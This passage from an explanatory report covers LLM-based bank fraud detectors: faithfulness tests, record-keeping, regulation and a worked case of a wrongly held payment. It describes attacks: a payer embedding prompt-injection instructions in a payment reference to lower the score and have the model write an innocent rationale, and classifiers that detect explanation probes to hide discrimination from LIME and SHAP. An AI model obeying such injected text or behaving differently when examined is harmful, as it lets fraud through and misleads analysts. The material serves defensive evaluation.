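| Appropriate response when a cited item disappears | 39% | 57% | 76% |
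| Wrong numbers or dates | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Invented policy | 14% | 5% | 2% |

Retrieval produced most of the gain in accuracy and citations. The remaining errors still matter, because if 88% of sentences are supported and errors are independent, a six-sentence rationale has a 46% chance of being fully supported.

The counterfactual results are harder to interpret because a separate set of rules or a small scoring model decides whether a change reversed the outcome. The 58% therefore reflects how this second program responded to the change, and the language model might not have changed its recommendation. Removing cited evidence is a more direct test because the language model has to run again. But a good result on that test depends partly on the model not citing the missing item, which the checking program already enforces.

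The paper also describes a test of irrelevant changes, such as reordering equivalent transactions, but gives no results for it, so it is unclear whether the model responds only to meaningful changes or to almost any change. The paper doesn't name the language models, give confidence intervals or separate the results by dataset. It also doesn't make clear how checks that run after the recommendation raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.62. The system is a good template for a bank to test, but the reported results don't show how faithful its explanations would be on real alerts.

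### Shifting attributions as a warning

An attack might also change which fields a detector relies on, and a bank could watch for that. Baviskar tested this idea on a neural network with two small hidden layers that predicted credit default. The attacker had full access to the network and could change each standardised field by up to 0.05. The attack reduced AUC from 0.735 to 0.658.

To measure how the attack changed the explanations, Baviskar calculated SHAP values for each record before and after it and compared the two lists by cosine similarity. Baviskar reports that the similarity often fell before AUC did, but gives no figures for this. Because the experiment has no timeline, "before" can only mean that smaller attacks changed the attributions while AUC stayed close to its original level. Yet even the smallest attack with a published result, a change of 0.01, cut AUC to about 0.71.

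A bank would face a more basic problem, because it receives only the disguised payment and has no original to compare it with. It could compare average attributions from month to month, but a few hundred frauds would barely change them. If 400 disguised frauds in a million payments each shifted the hour's attribution by 20 percentage points, the overall average would change by 0.008 points, probably less than Christmas shopping would change it.

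A bank can calculate attributions without waiting to learn which payments were fraudulent, which gives them an advantage over AUC as a warning. They would be more useful for small groups of linked payments. If 20 payments to related accounts all scored just below the threshold for the same unusual reason, an analyst should look at them. Baviskar's work is a reason to try such monitoring, but one author's experiment on a small credit model doesn't show that the monitoring would give useful warning of fraud.

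### What explanations give an adversary

Explanations can help analysts find both manipulation and wrong flags. If a payment's low score is explained by "the reference confirms approval", the analyst can see that the payer's own text lowered the score. If a payment is flagged because the payee is new, but the customer has paid that account for years, the analyst can release the payment and report a data error.

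The same information would help a thief evade the detector. A counterfactual such as "the bank would have released this at noon" shows the thief what to change, so he would need fewer of the three attempts that each stolen login allows. Attributions are less direct, but they show which fields are worth changing, and Kazoom and colleagues used SHAP values to guide their attack. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* therefore recommends restricting counterfactuals to authorised analysts and logging their use.

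Adversaries can also manipulate the explanation itself. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited how two popular attribution methods test a model on artificial records. SHAP mixes fields from different records, and LIME makes altered copies of one record and fits a simple model to the outputs. Many of these artificial records look unlike real ones, such as one that might combine a €4,800 payment with a daily total of €300.

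Slack and colleagues built classifiers that recognised the artificial records used to produce explanations. The classifiers discriminated by race or gender on real records but used a harmless field on artificial ones, so the explanation often hid the discrimination. The researchers demonstrated this on tabular data about credit, crime and reoffending.

That attack requires control of the model, so a dishonest supplier or employee could carry it out, but an ordinary payer could not. A payer could instead use prompt injection, putting one instruction in the payment reference to get a low score and another to make the model write an innocent reason for it. The analyst therefore shouldn't treat the score and the rationale as independent evidence.

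One alternative is to build the explanation into the detector. *Explainable Heterogeneous Anomaly Detection in Financial Networks via Adaptive Expert Routing* (Li and Fan, 2025) divides stock-market anomalies among four specialised networks, for problems such as price shocks and shortages of buyers and sellers. The weight on each network indicates the type of problem. These weights are part of the detector's calculation, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards. But the paper describes them only as proxies for the cause, so a bank would need to test them too.

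It is better to give each reader only the detail they need than to hide all explanations, which would protect the detector but make its mistakes harder to find. A customer needs to know that the bank has held the payment, how to confirm it, and any reasons the law requires the bank to give. An analyst needs the evidence and rationale for the case. The team that tests the model also needs attributions and counterfactuals across many cases, including real payments, because the model might recognise artificial records.

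### Checking one flagged payment

Suppose the detector gives the €4,800 transfer a score of 5, with the explanation that 2 a.m. is an unusual hour for this customer. An analyst can test that explanation by changing copies of the record and running them through the detector.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) provides a useful template for this check. Small open models chose between entries about films and people, then named a fact missing from an entry they had rejected. Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again, or, as a control, added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead.

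In one of the three main tests, the missing fact changed the model's choice clearly more often than the irrelevant sentence did, but the other two tests didn't confirm this. An irrelevant sentence could also change the choice, especially when Rastogi added it to the entry the model had named. An analyst who changed only the stated reason might therefore see the choice change and wrongly conclude that the reason mattered, when the model might have reacted to any edit.

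The check has six steps.

1. Compare the stated reason with the bank's records. In a pilot by Rastogi, about 32% of the specific complaints named a missing fact that was in fact present.
2. Run the original record ten times with the same model, prompt and retrieved cases, since identical requests can get different scores.
3. Change the stated reason and recalculate any fields that depend on it. Here, the analyst moves the transfer to 2 p.m.
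4. Make a similar edit that shouldn't matter, such as moving the transfer from 2:00 to 2:10 a.m.
5. Change a suspicious field that the rationale didn't mention. Here, the analyst replaces the new payee with one the customer has paid before.
6. Leave the reference blank. If the score rises, the payer's text was making the transfer look safer.

The results might look like this.

| Version | Average score | Runs in which the bank would hold the transfer |
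|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 10 of 10 |
| Sent at 2:10 a.m. | 4.8 | 10 of 10 |
| Sent at 2 p.m. | 4.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Known payee | 2.5 | 1 of 10 |
| Blank reference | 4.7 | 10 of 10 |

The hour made almost no difference, while the new payee made a large one, so the rationale was probably unfaithful. At 1.4 seconds each, the 50 runs would take 70 seconds.

If no single change affects the decision, the analyst should change the hour and the payee together, because either alone might be enough for the detector to hold the transfer. If the detector retrieves past cases, the analyst should also repeat the test with newly retrieved cases, because these may affect the score more than the edited field does.

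The transfer may still be fraudulent even though the stated reason was wrong. The analyst should keep the transfer on hold, call the customer, and record that the new payee, not the hour, changed the decision in the test.

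## Records, reasons and legal duties for flagged cases

The analyst's test showed that the €4,800 transfer stayed on hold because of the new payee, not the hour. The customer now needs a named person who can release the money and a way to challenge a refusal, and the bank needs someone with the authority to correct the detector. A second reviewer may also have to work out a year later why the bank acted as it did, and can only do so if the bank kept the right records.

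### What to store for each case

| Item | Entry for the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | Every field as received, including look-alike or invisible characters | Nobody can tell whether the payer tried to manipulate the detector |
| Normalised input | The cleaned text and the computed fields, such as the 24-hour total | A reviewer may test a different record from the one the model scored |
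| Model and prompt | Exact version, settings and the full prompt | An update since then may explain a different answer |
| Retrieved cases | Copies of all 20, with the labels they had at the time | The bank may have relabelled or deleted some of them |
| Score and threshold | 5; hold at 4 or 5 | A later change of threshold makes a correct hold look like a mistake |
| Other checks | The tabular model's score and anything the sanitizer removed | The language model gets the blame for another program's decision |
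| Rationale | The model's full text, which may not reflect what drove the score | The reviewer can't see what the first analyst read |
| Review | Name, time, action and reasons in the analyst's own words | Nobody answers for the decision |
| Later events | Complaint, outcome and corrections | The same error returns |

Staff should add corrections as new entries and leave the old ones in place, so that the record still shows what the bank knew when it acted.

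With a complete record, the bank can show what the model answered, but it can't rerun the decision if the supplier has retired that version of the model. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, by Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, describes a poll at a June 2024 workshop in which about two-thirds of 32 respondents said their organisations used another company's language model without modifying it. If the version the bank used is still available, the reviewer should run it several times, as the analyst did.

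The bank should also keep records of released payments, since a missed fraud may lead to a dispute years later. A million records at 10 kilobytes each take up only 10 gigabytes, so storage is cheap. Privacy is a harder constraint, because each record contains up to 20 payments that may belong to other customers. The bank has to remove those payments before it gives a customer a copy, and it needs a date for deleting the whole record.

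### Who answers for the decision

When the detector automatically holds a payment, whoever approved the threshold is responsible for the hold, so the bank should name that person in advance. Once an analyst opens the case, they become responsible for keeping or lifting the hold. Complaints should go to someone else, who can overrule the analyst and report faults in the model to its owner.

A human reviewer adds little if they nearly always agree with the detector. At the hypothetical bank, only 7.4% of alerts are fraud, so a reviewer who upheld half the alerts would be wrong about at least 85% of those. The bank can check whether reviewers agree too readily by tracking how often each one overturns a hold and by including some alerts that it already knows are false.

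### EU law

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties, including keeping logs and arranging human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness count as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain which systems the Commission would treat as high-risk.

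| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Scores a person's creditworthiness for a mortgage | Yes |
| Looks for forged documents in loan applications | No, if fraud detection is its main intended use |
| Screens for money laundering | No, unless the bank also intends it for credit assessment |
| Sets health or life insurance prices and also detects fraud | Yes, though a fraud feature that is a separate system falls outside |
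| Flags possible fraud in people's claims for essential public benefits | Yes |

A detector that only screens payments doesn't assess credit, so it normally falls outside this part of the list. The Commission's reason for including benefit claims is that a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal. A bank's hold on someone's rent payment can have the same effects, so the different treatment is a poor measure of how much harm a false alarm causes.

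Banks should be careful with systems that have more than one purpose. Under the draft guidelines, the fraud exception depends on a system's main purpose, but a single credit-scoring purpose is enough to make a system high-risk. A model that checks an applicant's documents and predicts repayment could therefore be hard to classify. So could a ledger detector that ranks employees by suspicion, because the high-risk list also covers systems that monitor workers' behaviour. The guidelines are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

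The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A private lender's system in service by 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Replacing the underlying language model might well count as such a change.

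Data-protection law already applies to payment screening. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a person to step in. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording this article.

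A one-hour hold probably doesn't affect a customer significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but a closed account or a missed house deposit might. Adding a token human reviewer doesn't necessarily take the decision outside Article 22. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where lenders drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that analysts almost always follow. In a 2025 case about a refused phone contract, the court said that people can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, so a rationale that doesn't reflect how the model reached its result would not be enough.

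### US and Canadian rules

For 15 years, the main US guidance on bank models was a letter called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators on 17 April, replaced that letter and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance recommends naming the people responsible for each stage of a model's life, keeping adequate documentation and subjecting models to "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. The guidance itself is not enforceable, but supervisors can act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice.

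The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. It could therefore cover only part of a single detector. The tabular model is covered, but a chatbot-style model that writes a score and a rationale probably isn't. A model that only computes embeddings for an ordinary classifier seems to be covered, since it generates no text. AnoLLM is harder to classify because it uses a generative model only to calculate probabilities. A bank would be unwise to validate only the covered part of a detector, since an error in either part can let fraud through.

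The gap may not last. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) said that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

Canada has taken a broader approach. In September 2025, its banking regulator, OSFI, published Guideline E-23, which explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. From 1 May 2027, when the guideline takes effect, OSFI will expect institutions to keep an inventory of their models and assign responsibility for them.

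US banks also have to report suspected crimes, whichever model raised the alert. They file suspicious activity reports with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, generally within 30 days of detecting the relevant facts, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. An alert should start an inquiry rather than trigger a report automatically, because most alerts are false. FinCEN already receives a large volume of reports, including 155,415 on the financial exploitation of older people in the year to June 2023, according to a statement from several regulators, including the credit-union regulator NCUA.

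### Giving reasons without tipping off a suspect

An honest customer needs to know why the bank stopped a payment, but the same information could warn a money launderer. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires a bank that refuses a payment to tell the customer, give reasons if possible, and explain how to correct factual mistakes, unless another law forbids it. EU anti-money-laundering law, for example, forbids banks from telling a customer that they have reported a suspicion or are analysing possible laundering. In the US, a bank must not reveal that a suspicious activity report exists, but it can discuss the payment itself.

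The conflict is smaller when the customer is the likely victim. If a fraudster has persuaded the customer to move their savings, the bank should describe the suspected scam to them in detail, since that may be the only way to stop it. The bank should say nothing to the owner of the receiving account, who may be a suspect.

From 10 July 2027, a new EU regulation on money laundering will require meaningful human involvement when an automated system leads a bank to refuse or end a customer relationship. The customer will be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision, unless the decision concerns a suspicion report.

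Restricting access by role makes accidental disclosure less likely.

| Role | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | That the bank has held the payment, how to confirm it or complain, and the reasons the law allows | Score, threshold, or changes that would get it released |
| Call-centre staff | The status of the payment and approved wording | Rationale, or whether a report exists |
| Fraud analyst and complaint reviewer | The full case record | The separate file of suspicion reports |
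| Reporting officer | The case record and the report file | |
| Model team | Case records without names | Identities and the report file |

A call-centre worker who doesn't know about a report can't reveal it. But the phrase "we can't discuss this" would reveal a report if staff used it only when one existed, so the bank should use the same first message for every hold and have the reporting officer clear every complaint reply. A long delay may still make a suspect wonder whether there is a report, and limiting who can see reports can't prevent that.

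The limits also shouldn't stop teams from working together. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Interagency Statement on Elder Financial Exploitation* recommends open communication between fraud, compliance and consumer-protection staff, within privacy law. Without that communication, one team might apologise for a hold while another is investigating the same account.

### When a stored alert becomes evidence

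A record that helps a customer challenge a hold can also help a fraud victim sue the bank for releasing a payment. In *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* (September 2026), the lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau argue that documented alerts and review decisions may shape such lawsuits in the US. They expect disputes over what a bank knew before it released a suspect payment and which records it must hand over.

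Hackard Law's *Elder Financial Exploitation* describes a case in which an elderly man sent more than $300,000 abroad over two weeks to a fake technician. The bank had flagged the transfers, and its compliance review became the basis of a claim against it. The law firm doesn't name the parties or give the outcome, so the case shows how lawyers may use such records but not whether courts will accept the argument.

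Releasing a flagged payment may be harder to defend if the bank had clear authority to stop it. Several US states permit or require financial institutions to hold payments that appear to be part of a scam against an older customer, according to American Banker's *Larry's Law, multiple lawsuits pressure banks to fight elder fraud*.

An alert is weak evidence that the bank knew about a fraud, since most alerts are false. The bank should store the fraud rate among similar alerts at the time of the alert, so that a court doesn't read a score of 5 out of 5 as near certainty. The analyst's note may matter more. Analysts should write down what they asked and what the customer answered, because "Customer confirmed" proves little if a fraudster had coached the customer.

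A bank that stores less would also lose the evidence that an analyst made a careful decision, and US courts can penalise a party that deletes records once it expects a lawsuit. Keeping suspicion reports in a separate file makes more sense. US rules make the reports confidential but not the underlying transactions, so a bank that mixes the two will have to separate them under pressure later.

### One wrongly blocked payment

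Now suppose the €4,800 transfer is legitimate. Ms Duarte, a nurse, sends it to a roofer in Portugal at 2 a.m., during a break on her night shift. The detector gives it a score of 5 and holds it. The bank uses its standard message to tell her about the hold and how to confirm the payment.

At 9:20 a.m., an analyst named Reyes phones her. She is asleep and doesn't answer. Reyes refuses the payment and writes "new payee, unusual hour, no reply". The refusal also adds the payment to the case store with the label "fraud", although nobody has confirmed that it was fraudulent.

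Ms Duarte complains that afternoon, saying she has paid this roofer twice before. The complaint goes to Haddad, who took no part in the refusal. Haddad finds both earlier payments under an account that the bank closed in March, when it moved Ms Duarte to a new one. The move erased her list of known payees. Haddad reruns the stored record ten times with the payee marked as known, and the detector holds the payment only once.

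That explains the score, but it doesn't prove that Ms Duarte sent the money. Haddad calls her on a number the bank has held for years, confirms the payment and sends it on Tuesday morning. The bank doesn't suspect money laundering, so Haddad can tell her that its records wrongly showed the roofer as a new payee. Haddad doesn't mention the score or the threshold.

Haddad then changes the label to "not fraud, confirmed by phone" and searches the case records for other decisions that used the wrong label. This search is possible only because the bank stores the cases retrieved for each decision. Three payments had Ms Duarte's transfer among their 20 retrieved cases, and the bank had held one of them. With the label corrected, the detector releases that payment in all ten reruns. An analyst checks the payment with the customer and then releases it.

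The model's owner discovers that the March move wiped the payee lists of 2,300 customers. The owner restores the lists, has analysts recheck 41 other refused payments and stops unconfirmed refusals from entering the case store as fraud. Before the change goes live, the bank repeats its robustness tests, because a restored payee list lowers the score of any payment a thief makes to an account on it.
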